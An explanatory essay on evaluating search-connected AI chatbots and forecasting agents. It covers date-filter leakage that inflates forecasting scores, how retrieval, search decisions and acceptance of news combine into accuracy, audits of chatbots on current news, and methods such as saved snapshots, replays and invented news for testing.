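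Another way to test a model is to ask it to predict something that has already happened, and let it search only pages from before the event. Researchers can then check its forecasts immediately instead of waiting months. This works only if later information stays out of the search results. Paleka and colleagues warned, from a few examples, that later information often gets in. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*.

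They took 393 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and retrieved about 100 pages for each from Google and from DuckDuckGo. Both search engines had instructions to return only pages from before the question opened. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded every page by how much later information it contained:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
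| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of it got in through the updated pages and new sidebars that Paleka and colleagues had described. El Lahib and colleagues also documented two other routes:

- Some pages gave the wrong date. One claimed a last update in 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
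- Some gave the answer by leaving something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settles whether there was one by 2024.

Leaks also increase over time. For questions that opened in 2021, 46.3% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025. The same model would probably score better on the same test next year.

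El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked major clues or the answer. In this test, nearly all the benefit of search came from the leaks.

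El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer away, so the effect on a full benchmark would be smaller. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page the same way both times. Its grades matched human grades on 76% of 134 sampled pages.

When the model saw only the pages that gave the answer, about 2.6 per question, it scored 0.129, slightly worse than when it also saw pages with strong clues. The researchers attribute this to corroboration, since extra pages help a model interpret a single surprising statement. That fits Xie and colleagues' experiments with several passages, where the number of passages supporting each side changed the answer.

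### Three chances multiplied together

Outside the laboratory, the changing web decides whether a model gets a changed fact right at all. Memory can only supply the old answer, so the product has to search, the search has to return a correct page, and the model has to accept that page against its memory. If each step is counted only among the cases that got through the step before, the chances multiply:

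accuracy = P(search) × P(correct page, given a search) × P(acceptance, given a correct page)

Suppose a club sells its captain this morning. A chatbot runs a web search for 80% of questions about the captain's club, and when it finds a correct report, it accepts it 80% of the time. Few outlets have the story yet, so only 30% of searches return a correct report, and the chatbot's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192, or about 19%. Two days later every sports site has the story and 90% of searches find it, so accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576, or about 58%. Accuracy has tripled with no change in the model or its behavior.

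Even if every search found the news, the chatbot would answer only 64% of questions correctly, because it still wouldn't search for a fifth of them and would reject a fifth of the correct pages it found.

A February 2026 audit suggests that retrieval is often the weakest step. For *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC news in six languages. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and 32.7% because it used a different source on a similar topic. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always answered correctly.

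Most of these questions asked for details, such as an exact figure or a named source in a story that had broken that day. The models had no remembered answer for the article to contradict, so the near-perfect acceptance probably doesn't carry over to questions like who leads a country.

The preprint behind the audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), also tested the models with search switched off. Their error rates rose by 31 to 46 points, but they still got 51% to 61% of the questions right. They could presumably rule out some of the options from general knowledge, or guess. This means a multiple-choice test would hide much of the change in the example. Say a model that misses the news still picks the right option 57% of the time, about the average in that test. Its score would be 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.57, or about 65%, on the first day and about 82% two days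 later. The gap between the two days shrinks from 39 points to 17. (For a changed fact the effect should be weaker, since the remembered answer would be sitting among the options.)

### Why the real figures are hard to forecast

In the example only one number moved. In practice all three can move, and often together. The next table varies the example one step at a time, starting from the second day. The numbers are still invented, but earlier experiments found effects like each of these:

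| Situation | Search | Correct page | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days after the news | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Question has no word like "now" or "latest" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 29% |
| The change sounds implausible | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Many pages agree | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 68% |

Whether a model searches depends on how the question is worded, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan found when they compared questions with and without a time word. It should also depend on how old the model's information is, but *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions to use a tool were poorly aligned with people's sense of how much time had passed. An agent may reuse an hour-old share price as readily as a birthplace it looked up an hour ago, even though the price is much more likely to have changed.

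Retrieval depends on factors outside the model. In the Stanford audit, 28.5% of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, which had published the stories in question, compared with 0.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. The BBC tells AI companies not to copy its pages and has threatened to sue those that do, so the gap may reflect which companies comply. A licensing deal could quickly change it. Search results also vary by language. The chatbots averaged at least 88.9% in every language except Hindi, where they averaged 79.3%, mainly because the search returned English pages on the same broad subject. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English industry site, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

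Whether a model accepts news depends on how plausible the news is and how many pages report it, and both may change over a few days. Early reports of a surprising event are scarce and hedged, so the event can be hard to find and believe on the first day. If so, accuracy would start below 19% and rise further than the example suggests.

Small changes in the question can reverse the ranking of products. The Stanford researchers rewrote the American and Canadian questions so that each contained one subtle falsehood, such as a quotation credited to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro spotted the most falsehoods, 80%, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok spotted 59% but had the most correct answers, because its searches often turned up the right facts anyway.

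Answers can also differ by chance. At 58% accuracy, two independent attempts at the same question would produce one right answer and one wrong answer about half the time, even if nothing had changed in between. Search adds to this variation because different queries lead to different pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs of one agent on the same forecasting question. All five started from a probability of 50% but soon diverged as their queries returned different evidence.

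The British fact-checking charity Full Fact measured this day-to-day variation in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly gave 2025, the year of the women's European title, on some days and 2022 on others. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

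Both mistakes more likely happened because the chatbots skipped the search on some days or found an old page than because coverage was slow. By the summer of 2026 the football result was a year old, and a change of prime minister is very widely reported. More coverage doesn't reliably stop errors, either. Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about false claims and fake images circulating online, and several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity had published articles about the claims and images.

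### The argument from frozen weights

A developer who tests a model carefully might expect the results to hold for as long as the model stays the same. Put as an argument, this runs:

1. The weights are fixed, so the model's response to a given input has a fixed distribution. If it gives the new club 80% of the time for one exact prompt today, it will do so 80% of the time next year.
2. Future inputs resemble the inputs in the tests.
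3. Therefore the rate of errors in the tests is a good estimate of the rate of errors in future use.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. An error rate is the average chance of an error across inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Under the first premise, the chance of an error on each input is fixed. Under the second, each input occurs about as often as it did in the tests.

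Live search leaves the first premise alone. The retrieved pages are part of the input. If a developer saved today's input and fed it back in a year's time, the distribution of answers would be the same. In the example of the captain, the 80% acceptance rate comes from the weights and would survive a replay. (The first premise covers the model, though, and a company can change the product around it at any time, for instance by rewriting the system prompt or moving users to another model under the same name.)

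The second premise fails because the same question now gives the model a different input every day. Xian and colleagues describe an agent as a model combined with a tool that has a date as a hidden setting. In a product connected to the web, that setting is always today's date, so it changes even when the model doesn't. A test run in March measured the agent with the date set to March.

How much this matters depends on how the inputs change. If only the mix of familiar kinds of input changes, the old test results are still usable, provided the testers reported a separate rate for each kind. A single overall rate shifts with the mix, as the calculation from ClashEval's figures showed.

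The problem is worse when the inputs are of a kind the tests never covered. No amount of testing on transfers would have shown OpenAI how its model would treat the news from Venezuela. Such cases keep appearing on the web, because people don't write tests for changes they don't expect.

Strictly speaking, the second premise is false even for models without search tools, because users' questions change from month to month after developers test the model. But a model without search has a smaller range of new inputs to deal with, because it doesn't receive pages of new claims from strangers, some true and some false, along with each question. A search tool puts unfamiliar text into the input exactly when the subject is news, which is when the model's memory is least reliable.

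### Saved pages, replays and invented news

Testers can bring the second premise closer to the truth in several ways. The simplest is to save the search results once and give every model the same ones, which removes the leaks and the drift and makes comparisons fair. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this for forecasting tests, with snapshots of the web taken before the outcome was known. But saved results freeze retrieval as it was on the day of the snapshot, so a high score shows that the model reads those pages well but not whether the product would have found them.

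A weaker version lets the live search engine rank the results and returns only pages from the snapshot. FutureSearch, a company that tests forecasting agents, built a system like this and acknowledges that the ranking reflects what is relevant now, so a page may come first because later events made it important.

Replay goes further by repeating a whole stretch of time. A developer could have saved what its search tool returned for Maduro's name during each hour of 3 January, then run a new model on each hour's results to see how much coverage it took to change the model's answer. Two questions asked two days apart can't show this. However, an agent writes its own queries, and a new model may request pages that the old one never did, so the developer has to save a large part of the web and not just the results. The new model may also have learned about the event in training, in which case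 the replay no longer tests how it handles news that contradicts its memory.

Murphy recreated past conditions for 400 forecasting questions, using models whose stated cutoffs fell before the questions' dates and four defences against leaks. The search engine filtered by date, a language model screened the results for later information, the data tools returned no later figures, and the agent couldn't open the sites that recorded the outcomes. A check with a second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. El Lahib and colleagues found it in a third of pages with a date filter alone, though the two studies used different search engines and judges. Even at 1.5%, if an agent read 20 results for a question and the leaks were spread evenly, it would see at least one leak in about a quarter of the questions.

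Both methods use events that have already happened. To find out how a model will treat news of a kind that hasn't happened yet, testers have to write the news themselves. They could take a few hundred real facts, invent a change to each, and vary the conditions that seem to matter. Three levels of plausibility, four numbers of agreeing pages and two wordings of the question make 24 combinations. Testing 100 invented changes for each would require 2,400 runs, which takes little compute. Testers would get an acceptance rate for each combination instead of one overall figure, so a developer could at least estimate how the model would respond to a sudden, thinly reported shock.

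The weakness of this test is that its documents are invented. A model that treats real news from after its cutoff as fiction, as Gemini 3 did, has better grounds for rejecting an invented page, and if it does, the tester can't tell whether it would have rejected a real one. If a tester invents a transfer for a real footballer, the claim contradicts the model's memory, as the test requires, but it also contradicts the rest of the web. The club's squad page, last weekend's match report and the player's own posts would all show him still at his real club, and a capable agent would check them. The tester then has to invent consistent versions of those too, or cut the agent off from the web and test something other than the product. Xiao and Yu avoided this problem by inventing the people as well, but then the model had no memories of them for the documents to contradict.

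Testers who want real documents about events that no model has seen have to wait for the events to happen. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet, and the Stanford researchers wrote new questions from each day's news. The results arrive slowly, and each applies to the product as it was on the day of the test.
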